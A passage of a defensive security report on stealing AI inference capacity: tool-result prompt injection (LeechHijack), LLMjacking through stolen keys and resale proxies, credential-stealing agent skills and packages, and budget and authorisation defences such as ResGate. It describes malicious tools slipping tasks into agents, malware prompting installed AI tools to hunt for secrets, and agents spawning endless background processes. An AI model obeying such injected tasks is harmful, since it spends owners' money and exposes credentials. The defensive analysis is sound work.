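Loops also occur without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that deployed agents got caught in conversations that consumed resources and responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition.

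The names used in threat catalogues and papers can mislead a defender. Shen and colleagues list denial of wallet as a threat in which crafted chains of tools cause unbounded loops. A LeechHijack task ends after one answer, so a team that looked only for unbounded loops would miss it. *MalTool* (2026) uses "resource hijacking" for a tool whose own code ties up the processors of the machine it runs on. The model does none of that work, and the evidence is in the machine's load, not the agent's transcript.

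### What stolen answers are worth

As in other thefts through an agent, the thief gains less than the organisation loses. Suppose an extra task uses 5,700 tokens of input and 300 tokens of output. On GPT-6.2 Sol, it costs the organisation about 1.4 cents if none of the input is cached, and somewhat less if most of it is. The thief could buy the same answer directly, with 150 tokens of input and 300 of output, for about a third of a cent. At that price, stealing $1,000 worth of answers in a day would take about 300,000 successful injections.

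The attack makes little financial sense for anyone who can buy tokens, unless the tool is extremely popular. It makes more sense for someone whom the providers have banned or who wants the requests to appear under another name. Such a tool also poses a greater risk to an organisation than the cents it costs, because a publisher who can insert an exam question into the agent's work can insert a request for confidential files in the same way.

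The stolen answers are also worth less because they are lower in quality and the thief can't tell which ones are wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that an attacker could send the same task to several victims and combine their answers, though they did not test the idea. A simple calculation, starting from DeepSeek's 77.25%, shows how much taking the majority answer might help on multiple-choice questions.

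| Victims per question | Correct, if all errors are independent | Correct, if victims share the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 87% | 84% |
| 5 | 92% | 86% |

The middle column overstates the thief's accuracy when all the victims run the same model. DeepSeek's published score is 87.10%, so it gets about 13% of the questions wrong even under good conditions, and other copies will tend to make the same mistakes. The last column is based on the assumption that copies always share these mistakes, and that only the errors caused by the hijacking vary from victim to victim. Under that assumption, pooling the victims' answers can bring the thief close to the model's normal accuracy but never above it. If the victims used different models, the result could be closer to the middle column.

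Pooling helps much less when the individual answers are often wrong. Choosing the most common of five answers would raise Gemini's accuracy from 43.62% to about 57%, even if the wrong answers were independent and spread evenly over the other options.

So the reply is sound for questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as classifying or labelling data. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that thieves would mainly want to gather information and produce text from templates. Five product descriptions have no majority answer, so the thief would need a person or another model to choose among them, which costs money and removes part of the reason for stealing. Zhang and colleagues did not try the attack on long tasks with many steps, where they expect it to succeed less often.

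Pooling also gives defenders another chance to catch the thief. Sending each question to three victims requires three times as many injections and leaves the same task in three sets of records. In a large organisation, several of those victims may be colleagues who installed the same tool. If the same odd question appears in several people's sessions, each time in a result from that tool, it is very hard to explain innocently, whereas a single instance might come from a curious employee.

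## Finding the credentials that compromised clients and packages expose

A thief who copies the client's credential can call the model directly, without fooling an agent. This kind of theft has caused the largest losses on public record.

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that attackers had sent more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's model service, 61,000 of them within three hours in July. About 95% of what the attackers sent was role-play, most of it adult. One prompt came from a student in Russia, where sanctions had made legitimate access difficult. Sysdig could read the prompts only because these attackers had not checked whether the account logged them, so more careful attackers may use stolen access differently.

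### What the thefts have cost

The highest figures for fraudulent charges come from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant worked on several thefts in 2026 at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, charges passed $100,000 in one day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

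Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one of the worst cases. An attacker who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim owed nearly $1 million. That is a little under $2 a call, roughly the price of 200,000 uncached input tokens and 10,000 output tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, so Jet Night's customers were probably sending long requests, and some may have been running coding agents. At that rate of spending, an account would have reached Anthropic's highest standard cap of $200,000 a month in under two hours.

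CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) does not report the bill for the May 2026 theft, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An unknown share of those requests returned errors, so the attacker's customers received fewer than 200,000 answers.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots, decoy systems set up by their company, Pillar Security. The count therefore measures attempts, and no customer lost money. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers, apparently as a way into internal systems.

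An organisation cannot use these figures to estimate its risk of theft. They all come from companies that sell security products or services, and each company chose which cases to publish. Incident responders also see mainly the victims who lost enough to call for help. Nobody has published how many deployments exist, what share of them lost a credential, or what a typical theft cost.

Unit 42 also describes a theft that cost nearly $1 million, as does Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*. None of the three companies names the victim, so they may be describing the same theft. Press summaries can also exaggerate. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns of $100,000 bills within minutes, while the passages quoted from Google refer to hours and days. The cases still help an organisation decide how large and sudden a loss to prepare for.

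### How resellers use stolen keys

Google found that one group often breaks in and another sells the access. It calls the sellers LLM Mixers. Unit 42 calls their services transfer stations and has found many of them advertising on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. A sale works roughly as follows:

1. The first group obtains API keys or cloud credentials and passes them to the reseller.
2. The reseller loads them into a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests from customers and forwards them to the model providers.
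3. A customer buys a plan and connects to the proxy instead of the provider.
4. For each request, the proxy picks one of the stolen credentials, forwards the request under it and returns the answer. It also meters the customer's use.
5. The provider bills the credential's owner.

The provider sees the victim's key and the proxy's address, but not the customer's address. In one case, the attacker registered a domain that resembled one of the victim's internal hosts and routed the victim's model access through it to a resale service. If a victim revokes a key, the proxy can switch to another. Keys sometimes run short, though. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys, according to Help Net Security.

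Jet Night charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service can profit only by using stolen keys. One victim's calls over eight hours cost as much as Jet Night would collect in a month from about 16,700 subscribers, which supports this view. A reseller who pays nothing for tokens can profit at almost any price, and has to charge less than the real providers because few people would pay full price for an unreliable service from a stranger.

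But a low price alone does not prove theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who open accounts automatically to use up free trials, or pool several accounts behind one relay and share the cost. Unit 42 warns that a reseller may also send requests to a weaker model than the customer paid for. The evidence against Jet Night is stronger because Google also connected it to an attacker with stolen keys.

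Demand for AI accounts seems to be growing. SecurityBrief reports that their average underground price more than doubled in 2026. Silver.inc, the resale service that Cohen and Fogel investigated, offered access to more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Even a forgotten technical account that holds no interesting data is now worth stealing if it can call a model.

### Where to search and who can revoke

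The person who finds a leaked credential often can't revoke it, so for each place where credentials leak, an organisation should decide in advance who can revoke them.

| Place | What to search for | Who can revoke the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service accounts | Long-term keys, and rights to enable models, create keys or raise quotas | The organisation's cloud administrator |
| Code repositories | Keys in current files, earlier versions and copies | Whoever administers the account behind the key |
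| Client settings | Plaintext keys in configuration files and environment variables | The administrator of the model account |
| Malicious packages and skills | Known bad versions, and every credential the machine could read | The administrator of each affected account |
| Tools with built-in keys | Keys in the source code and bundled files | The owner of the key, usually the tool's developer |
| Browser sessions | Company logins in stolen data | The administrator of the identity provider, or the AI provider |

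### Cloud accounts that can grant themselves more

Cloud credentials are the best place to start. In the Google and Mandiant cases, attackers most often got in with a service account key (which a program uses to log in to a cloud), a GitHub access token or an active session token. An attacker can also use such a credential to create others, so the damage may extend far beyond the account's normal activity.

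In CrowdStrike's case from May 2026, the attacker had a long-term access key for a cloud identity, but the first attempts to call a model failed, partly because nobody had completed a form the cloud provider required. The identity could create a temporary session with administrator permissions. The attacker apparently used that session to submit the form and then began sending requests.

In another case, a group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used stolen access to create more API keys and switch on AI services, and it soon ran up more than $100,000 in charges. In several of Mandiant's cases, the AI services had been off when the attacker arrived, so an organisation can be billed for a cloud provider's models even if it has never used them. Sysdig had already warned in 2024 that leaving models disabled is not a security measure.

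An administrator should list, for every service account, whether it can enable a model service, accept a paid agreement, create keys or other accounts, or raise a quota. A program that only sends prompts to one model needs none of these rights. The administrator should also look for accounts that nobody recognises, even if their names are plausible. The attackers disguised one of their backdoor accounts as an internal tool for optimising bills.

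Disabling the stolen key may not stop the theft, because any temporary sessions, keys and accounts that the attacker created may still work. The cloud administrator has to find and disable each one. TechRadar cites a case in which the attacker continually created and deleted service accounts to get around rate limits, so a day-old list of accounts would have been out of date.

### Keys in repositories

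Developers sometimes publish code that contains a key. Unit 42 has seen attackers connect accidentally exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. If a key has appeared in a public repository, even briefly, the organisation should revoke it at once, before investigating whether anyone used it.

Deleting the key from the file does not help much, because the key remains in the repository's history and may also remain in forks, which are independent copies made by other people. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that secrets removed from the original repositories survived in more than 50 forks. A developer can't clean up other people's forks, but revoking the key makes every copy harmless.

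Replacing a key in a program's configuration leaves the old one working until someone revokes it with the provider. This is easy to overlook because the program runs normally with the new key.

The search should cover private repositories and include access tokens for GitHub itself. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion in which the attacker entered the victim's cloud through an exposed GitHub token and then enabled AI services. A search for model keys alone would have missed that token.

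### Keys in client settings

Many coding assistants read their API key from a plain text file on the developer's computer. Infostealers, malware that copies login data from infected machines, used to search mainly browser data. Some now also search the configuration files of coding assistants.

Okta examined data from 5,871 infected machines that a seller gave away on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That is at most one machine in 245, but sellers give away such data as a sample and may keep the best of it for paying customers. Okta also mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a single stolen key.

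Moving the key from a file to an environment variable offers little protection, because programs can inherit these settings from the program that starts them. CrowdStrike's honeypots caught an attacker trying to install an MCP server configuration that would read its parent program's environment variables and send them to an outside address. An administrator should therefore check clients for keys and for MCP servers that nobody remembers adding. The client should pass each server only the variables it needs.

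The administrator of the model account can revoke a leaked key in the provider's console. If several programs share the key, they will all stop working, so people may be tempted to wait. A list of the programs that use each key makes it easier to act quickly.

### Malicious packages

Developers build software from packages, reusable code they download from public registries such as npm. A malicious package can run code on a developer's machine and copy any credentials it finds. Unit 42 describes npm packages that spread by infecting the code the developer publishes next.

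According to CrowdStrike (2026), a group linked to North Korea added a malicious package to at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes another group, UNC6780, which collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The group has also claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway.

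Google Threat Intelligence Group found that QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer from 2025, prompted AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. If the tools ran on a paid account, the victim paid for the search.

An organisation can check whether it is affected by comparing its lock files, which record the exact version of each package in a project, with published lists of compromised versions. If a version matches, the organisation should assume that the attacker has every credential the machine could read. A build server may hold keys for many projects. Removing the package from the registry does not disable credentials that the attacker has already copied. Staff have to revoke each of these and put the replacements only on a clean machine, or the malware may copy the replacements too.

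### Agent skills

An agent skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts attached. Once installed, it usually runs with all the user's permissions. The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, placed malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent program OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had traced at least 1,184 of these skills to 12 publishers by early February 2026. They installed infostealers that took API keys for language models along with passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

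Two studies looked for malicious skills on the registry SkillsMP and found different rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 136 among 73,193 skills in January 2026, or about one in 540. Chen and colleagues confirmed 83 in a random sample of 17,022 taken in February, or about one in 205. The registry more than doubled between the two snapshots, and the teams used different tests, so the difference does not establish a trend. Neither study measured how often people install these skills, which matters more to a defender than how many the registry lists.

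A few publishers account for many of the malicious skills found. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two registries, and one account published 677 of the ClawHavoc skills. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 247 of 703 malicious skills targeted cryptocurrency, and most of those 247 came from a single account. Blocking these publishers would help for a while, but at the time of ClawHavoc anyone with a week-old account could publish on ClawHub. An organisation is safer if it allows only skills that it has reviewed.

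ClawHub now scans every new skill automatically. That should catch some malicious skills, but a scanner that examines only the code or only the instructions will miss many leaks. In 76.3% of the affected skills that Chen and colleagues found, the leak depended on both the code and the instructions. A reviewer has to compare the skill's description with what its scripts do. For example, one skill offered weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credentials file and sent it to an outside address.

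*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found that 35 of 82 hidden malicious skills aimed to steal credentials. One of them searched the project for environment files, private keys, service account files and cloud configuration. An administrator can search a developer's machine for the same files to see what such a skill would have found. Another skill sent every API call through a proxy chosen by its author, so reviewers should also look for unexplained proxy addresses.

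Chen and colleagues found leaks in 520 skills, 437 of which leaked credentials by mistake rather than maliciously, most often through debugging messages. A developer might have a script print an access token during testing and forget to remove that line. Normally only the user sees the message, but an agent program adds it to the model's context. Someone who can get the agent to read their text may then be able to extract the token.

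The token also ends up in any transcript the organisation keeps as evidence of stolen work. The organisation should search its transcripts for credentials, revoke any it finds and restrict who can read the files.

### Tools that contain someone's key

Some developers publish tools with a model key written directly into the code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,403 MCP servers and found several with working keys, including a Gemini key in a server for Excel files. It also reports cryptographic mistakes in 19.7% of the 720 servers that used cryptography. That figure includes other errors, such as outdated encryption, so it is not the share of servers that leak keys.

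Chen and colleagues found credentials in the code or accompanying files of 107 agent skills, about 0.6% of their sample. These included API keys, passwords and other secrets. In 72% of the cases, the project's history showed signs of AI-assisted programming. The researchers suggest that AI coding tools spread the habit of leaving credentials in these files, but they do not report how common such signs are in skills without leaked credentials. If most skills come from AI-assisted projects, the 72% may be little evidence of a link.

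An organisation that publishes tools should search every release, including example files and configuration, for its own keys. Yan and colleagues checked whether leaked keys still worked by requesting account information, which costs nothing because no model runs. An organisation hardly needs this check for its own keys, since it should revoke any published key whether or not it still works.

If the key in a tool belongs to someone else, the organisation that installed the tool can't revoke it, but it can notify the developer or the provider. Vendors revoked several keys after Yan and colleagues reported them. In the meantime, the organisation should stop using the tool, because its prompts may be running through a stranger's account and the tool could stop working at any moment. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of the skill ecosystem, found that attackers sometimes deliberately put authentication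 tokens in malicious skills.

### Stolen sessions

A thief who copies a session token may be able to use the account without the password or a second login check. In the August 2026 data, Okta found 561 session tokens for Anthropic on 404 machines, and 164 of those tokens had not expired. The data also included thousands of encrypted login tokens, most from OpenAI.

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. That conclusion depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 machines. Google uses one login for all its services, so many of those machines' users may never have used its AI products. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. Okta also used expiry dates to judge whether session tokens still worked, but a provider can end a session early, so some of the 164 tokens may no longer have worked.

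A stolen administrator session is much more dangerous than an ordinary user's, which gives the thief that user's allowance. Unit 42 has found that attackers use privileged developer accounts to create API keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts. These keys may keep working after the session ends, so the organisation should check which keys the account has created.

Few organisations can search criminal markets themselves, but some security companies sell a service that alerts customers when their logins appear in stolen data. If employees log in through the organisation's identity provider, its administrator can end their sessions centrally. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* recommends automating this step, so that an alert immediately revokes the user's tokens and closes their cloud sessions. For accounts that employees opened on their own, the employee or the AI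 provider has to end the session. Changing the password may not be enough, because some services leave existing sessions open.

### Endpoints with no password

A thief needs no credential when an organisation that runs its own model leaves the server open to the internet, often in a test environment that nobody thinks of as public. Thieves can also use public chatbots that have no usage limits, and Google has seen people get customer support bots to write code for them.

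Cohen and Fogel found that attackers usually began trying to exploit an endpoint within hours of it appearing in search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines. An administrator can look up the organisation's public addresses in the same search engines to find exposed MCP servers and model servers such as Ollama and vLLM. These servers have no credential to revoke, so whoever runs them has to take them off the public internet or require a login.

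## Limiting what each tool and client can spend

An organisation can't count on finding every exposed key or malicious tool, so it also has to limit how much each one could cost. It first has to give each tool and client a separate identity, because a budget covers everything that shares an identity. If twelve programs share a key, the organisation can't cap one of them without capping the other eleven.

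### A separate identity for each client

Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes how an organisation can divide its account into workspaces (by default, up to 100), each with its own keys, spending limit and rate limits. OpenAI calls its equivalent a project. A program that runs unattended should have its own workspace and a service account, so that its access doesn't depend on any employee's login.

A thief who steals a key bound to one workspace can spend only that workspace's budget. With an unbound key, the caller names the workspace in each request, so a thief could use up one workspace's budget and move on to the next. Anthropic's older workspace keys also keep working after an employee loses access to the workspace, while personal keys stop working.

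Anthropic warns that the spending limit on its default workspace may not cover usage from the web console, agents that Anthropic hosts or some Claude Code logins. Only the organisation-wide limit covers all of these, so the default workspace is a poor place for risky tools and clients.

A tool that uses the client's model has no identity of its own, so its spending appears under the client's identity. An administrator who wants to try an unfamiliar tool can run it in a second copy of the client, with a separate key and a small budget.

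### How long a stolen credential can spend

In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth recommends short-lived credentials that give access to one specific model. The most a thief can spend with a copied credential is roughly the account's maximum spending rate multiplied by the credential's remaining life.

If an administrator limits a workspace to 100,000 uncached input tokens and 5,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5, its usage can cost up to 50 cents a minute at list prices, plus the cost of any cached reads.

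| Copied credential | Most a thief could spend |
|---|---|
| Access token that expires in 10 minutes | $5 |
| Key that expires in 12 hours | $360 |
| Fixed key that nobody revokes for 30 days | $21,600 |

Without the workspace limit, a thief using the full rate in Anthropic's top standard tier could spend $800 in 10 minutes. The thief might not reach that rate at once, because Anthropic also limits how far usage of a model can rise above its recent peak each minute. These ramp limits don't apply to batch jobs or cached reads.

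The first two rows assume that the thief has only a copy and can't get a new credential through the client.

### Which models, and how many tokens

A client that summarises documents rarely needs the strongest model. Tokens cost four times as much on GPT-6.2 Astra as on GPT-6.2 Sol, so restricting the client to Sol cuts the possible loss from the same number of tokens by three quarters. The restriction probably also makes the credential less attractive to resellers, whose customers want the best models.

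OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* describes request and token limits for each model within a project. Administrators can choose which models each user or group may call through Amazon Bedrock Gateway, according to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026). AWS announced these controls in December 2026.

The client can also cap the output of each request. A cap of 1,000 tokens limits the output cost of a call to one cent on Sol. Output is only a small part of an agent's bill, so the client should limit the length of the context too. Reducing the context from 119,000 tokens, the median that Zhu and colleagues measured, to 50,000 would cut the cost of re-reading it from 1.2 cents a step to half a cent, though the agent may work less well if it loses text it needs.

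Limits enforced by the client restrict its tools, but not a thief who has copied the key and calls the model from another program. The provider or a central proxy has to enforce any limit that should also apply to the thief.

### Which budgets stop calls

Providers use the word "budget" both for limits that block calls and for notices that someone has spent too much. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that an alert sends a message while calls continue, whereas a hard limit makes them fail. The hard limit has its own switch, so entering an amount doesn't turn it on. Microsoft's *Tutorial* describes Azure budgets that only notify. Google Cloud offers both kinds, and describes caps that block in *Manage spend cap budgets* and budgets that notify in *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a self-hosted proxy that can cap each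 developer's spending.

| Control | At the limit | Scope and period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Blocks calls | Organisation or project, monthly | Short; slight overrun possible |
| Anthropic spend limit | Blocks calls | Organisation or workspace, monthly | Not stated |
| Claude apps gateway | Blocks the next call | Each developer; daily, weekly or monthly | Adds the cost after each response |
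| Google Cloud spend cap | Blocks new calls | One service in one project, monthly | Not instant |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Sends a notice | Flexible | Cost data usually within a day, sometimes later |
| AWS Budgets | Sends a notice; can also change permissions | Flexible | Data typically updated every 8 to 12 hours |
| Azure budget | Sends a notice | Flexible; monthly, quarterly or yearly | Data after 8 to 24 hours, checked every 24 |

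Bedrock Gateway can also block calls. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that the gateway checks the budget of a user, group or application before a request reaches the model, and that administrators can see spending within minutes.

These delays matter because thefts can be fast. The attacker who supplied Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, so the whole theft could have happened between two updates of AWS Budgets. AWS warns that costs may pass the threshold before it can send a notice. On Azure, even with normal processing times, the email could arrive about 49 hours after the first stolen call.

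Spending can also exceed limits that block requests. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about 10 minutes in enforcing project caps in AI Studio, and the customer pays for any usage during that time. Ten minutes at the Jet Night attacker's average rate would cost about $21,000. Google Cloud also lets requests already under way finish after the cap is reached, and suggests setting the cap slightly below the most the organisation is willing to pay.

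An organisation can set some budget alerts to cut off spending automatically. AWS Budgets can apply a policy that denies permissions, and a Google Cloud budget alert can trigger a program that disables billing for a project, but both depend on delayed data. *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*, on AWS re:Post, describes a workaround from before Bedrock Gateway had budgets. One version reads billing data and reacts in about an hour. The other reads logs of model calls, reacts almost immediately and costs about $15.50 a month to run.

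Administrators should test a limit before relying on it, because providers change how limits behave. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly cap on OpenAI projects that rejected further requests once spending reached it. Users in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, later reported that requests were no longer blocked. OpenAI's current hard limits block them again. An administrator can set a very low limit on a test project, spend past it and check whether further requests are rejected.

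The test should also record the error the client receives. OpenAI's hard limit returns error 429, the same number as an ordinary rate limit, along with a more specific code. A client that reads only the number may mistake an exhausted budget for a busy service and keep retrying. Staff would then see an unreliable model, with no sign that someone had used up the month's budget.

### Gaps in a budget

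A Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project. It doesn't limit spending if an attacker enables a model service in another project, as happened in several of the cases Google and Mandiant investigated. Administrators therefore also need caps or restrictions on projects that have never used AI.

The settings can be misleading in other ways. In Anthropic's gateway, a group cap applies to each member separately, so a cap of $100 a day for 50 contractors allows $5,000 a day. The gateway also estimates prices, and assumes $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for any model it doesn't recognise. If it didn't recognise Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 and $40, a $100 cap would allow $160 of ordinary use.

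If the gateway can't reach its database, it lets requests through by default. An administrator can make it refuse them instead, but then everyone's work stops whenever the database fails.

Anyone who can change a limit can make it useless, and Unit 42 found attackers with privileged accounts doing this. People and programs that call the model should therefore not have permission to edit budgets. On Google Cloud, lifting a cap after it has taken effect leaves it off for the rest of the month unless someone raises the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps. Either change should immediately trigger an alert to someone other than the person who made it.

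### Whether to let a budget stop a service

Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that paid services should block further use at a spending limit unless the customer opts out. A warning sent at midnight doesn't help a customer who is asleep while a program keeps spending. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, though some may object that they don't want their applications to fail.

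That seems right for experiments and internal tools. It is less clear for a service that customers depend on, because an attacker can deliberately use up the budget to shut the service down. Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that AWS's new project spending limits pause the whole project, and advises owners to find out what happens to a public application before relying on them. AWS is introducing the limits gradually and only for new customers.

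Separate identities make limits easier to choose because each identity can have its own. The customer service can have a high hard limit with several alerts below it, while a new coding tool has a low one. If the tool's key leaks, the thief can exhaust the tool's budget but can't use the service's.

### A cap for an agent with a known cost

Suppose an agent checks 200 invoices a day. The median task costs 50 cents, and about two thirds of tasks cost between 25 cents and $1. If the costs follow a log-normal distribution, in which most tasks are cheap and a few are much more expensive, the average is 64 cents. The monthly and daily budgets above don't distinguish one task from another, so the program that runs the agent adds up the cost of each task and stops at a cap.

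| Cap per task | Share of honest tasks cut off | Honest tasks cut off | Most a thief could take per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 15.9% | 32 a day | $89 |
| $2 | 2.3% | 4 or 5 a day | $276 |
| $4 | 0.13% | About one every four days | $673 |

The figures in the last column apply if a compromised tool adds work to every task until spending reaches the cap. Under the $2 cap, the agent's legitimate work averages 62 cents a task, which leaves $1.38 a task for the thief, or $276 over 200 tasks.

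The $2 cap looks like the best of the three. Only four or five legitimate tasks a day would reach it, so the program could pause them and ask a person whether to continue. With the $4 cap, that person would have almost no tasks to review, but the possible loss would more than double.

A daily budget can be much tighter, because cheap and expensive tasks largely balance out over a day. Under the $2 cap, legitimate spending averages $124 a day, with a standard deviation of about $6 if the tasks are independent. A budget of $150 would almost never interrupt legitimate work, and it would leave a compromised tool about $26 to spend on an average day.

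Workloads vary, though. If some days bring 300 invoices, the budget has to be about $210, so a thief could take $86 on a normal day. It would be better to let the budget grow with the number of invoices, for example by 75 cents for each one that arrives. The count has to come from the invoice system, because a tool or thief might be able to inflate a count kept by the agent.

A thief with a copied key could start just after the daily reset and spend the whole $150, leaving the agent idle until the next day. If the organisation had only a monthly limit of $4,500, which is the same rate over 30 days, the thief could spend it all on the first day. A monthly limit alone is therefore a weak defence, even if it blocks calls promptly.

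None of these limits would stop a thief who uses only a little capacity at a time. One extra question per invoice would cost $2.80 a day, at the 1.4 cents estimated earlier for GPT-6.2 Sol. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that attackers who avoid very high token use may go unnoticed.

The distribution is an assumption, so an administrator should replace it with the costs of a few hundred real tasks. It has some support from the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. A log-normal distribution with the same median and average cost as those sessions predicts that one session in a hundred costs $145 or more, and the actual figure was $178.

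Task caps are not useful for those sessions, because a cap that cut off only 1% of them would have to be $178, about 290 times the median cost. A general coding assistant needs a generous daily budget for each developer instead.

### Checking who is asking

A budget limits the amount spent, whoever benefits. ResGate, the defence that Zeng and colleagues propose, tries to stop unauthorised work before it begins. It works in three steps:

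1. The program around the agent attaches the requester's verified identity. ResGate ignores any claim of permission in the request itself.
2. A small language model reads the request and extracts which kind of resource it would use, for what purpose, and whether it would read the resource's status, consume it, transfer it or do something else with it.
3. Fixed code looks up the identity, the kind of resource and the action in an allowlist. If the combination is missing or the model's output is unusable, the code rejects the request.

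The small model can misread a request, but neither it nor the agent can change the list. An attacker's claim of "I have approval" has no effect on the fixed code.

Zeng and colleagues compared ResGate with three other defences on the agent program OpenClaw, using their benchmark of attempts to get an agent to use resources for an attacker. One of the three, Prompt Defense, adds a written safety policy to the agent's instructions. The other two, AgentDoG and LlamaFirewall, are existing security tools.

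| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Authorised tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| AgentDoG | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| Prompt Defense | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| LlamaFirewall | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 89.3% |

For model quotas and budgets, the category closest to inference capacity, ResGate reduced attack success from 93.9% to 19.3%. It did much worse at protecting private knowledge, where 58.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 50.3% under LlamaFirewall. This is probably because a request for an internal document looks like an ordinary question, so the small model doesn't detect that the request uses anything valuable.

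The test was easy for a system that checks identity. Every attacker was anonymous and was allowed only to read a resource's status, while every honest user had permission for everything. Rejecting all anonymous requests would have stopped every attack without blocking any honest task. The attacks that passed ResGate therefore show how often the small model misread a request. They reveal little about how well the allowlist would work in a company where people have different permissions, or in a public service where strangers make legitimate requests.

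The 23.6% is also a calculated figure. Zeng and colleagues gave ResGate the 750 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent and counted each one it let through as a success, without running it again. ResGate stopped about 72% of them. An attacker who knew about ResGate might get more attacks past it by rewording requests.

The small average loss on authorised tasks combines larger changes in both directions. The success rate fell from 95.3% to 78.0% on tasks that involved sending messages or dealing with other people. It rose from 85.3% to 97.3% on computing hardware tasks, which is odd because a filter that only accepts or rejects requests can't make an agent more capable. Part of the difference probably comes from variation between runs, so the true loss for honest users may be larger than the average.

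ResGate also does not authorise requests by purpose. The small model records the purpose of a request, but the fixed code never uses it, so an employee with permission to spend the model budget could spend it on a private project. An organisation could add permitted purposes to the allowlist, but something, probably another model, would then have to judge whether a free-text description matches one of them. An attacker could try to mislead that model.

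More seriously, ResGate examines only the first request, so it misses work that arrives later in a tool's result, as in LeechHijack. The real requester at that point is the tool's publisher, whose identity nothing checks.

ResGate could in principle check each tool result too. A check that read 2,000 tokens and wrote 100 would cost half a cent on GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 1.6 cents for the median agent step. A cheaper model would reduce the cost. But ResGate would have to apply a different test, which is whether the work in the result serves the user's original request.

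### Authorising each call

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone without authority can trick it into misusing the authority it has. Zeng and colleagues point to a paper on this problem in agents, David Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which distinguishes access to a tool from authorisation for each call. For example, an agent may be allowed to use the email tool but not to send a particular message requested in the text of a web page.

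*AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) describes a system developed at IBM Research that checks the size of each call. It is meant to stop an agent from overloading a tool, for example by requesting thousands of images at once. Before deployment, a language model reads each tool's description and identifies the inputs that control how much work the tool does. The system then tests the tool under increasing load to find a safe maximum for each input. When the agent calls the tool, fixed code in the gateway rejects any value above the maximum.

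In the first step, the language model correctly classified 92% of 937 tools from 56 MCP servers by whether they had inputs that could cause excessive use. It missed about 63 of the 441 tools that had such inputs.

The evidence that AEGIS protects a server is weaker. The researchers built one server that returns small images and found that it worked reliably with up to 10 images per request. Then 200 simulated users each requested 1,000 images. Without AEGIS, 196 of the requests failed. With it, all 200 are listed as successful, even though they exceeded the limit of 10 and should have been rejected. The server evidently stayed up, but it isn't clear that any user received images. The results table also lists an average processor load higher than the maximum, so its details may be unreliable.

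Finding that one limit took 118 test runs of about eight minutes each, or nearly 16 hours. An organisation with hundreds of tools would have to choose which ones to test.

AEGIS would do little against theft of inference capacity. Priya and colleagues assume that the agent or the user makes excessive requests and that the tool needs protection, but in this kind of theft the tool may be the attacker. It can send the model a task in a result of normal size and receive the answer in an input of normal size. AEGIS also lets through, unchecked, any call to a tool it hasn't analysed, and administrators have most reason to distrust newly installed tools. It could still reduce waste, because a search tool that returns 10 records instead of 1,000 gives the model far less text to re-read.

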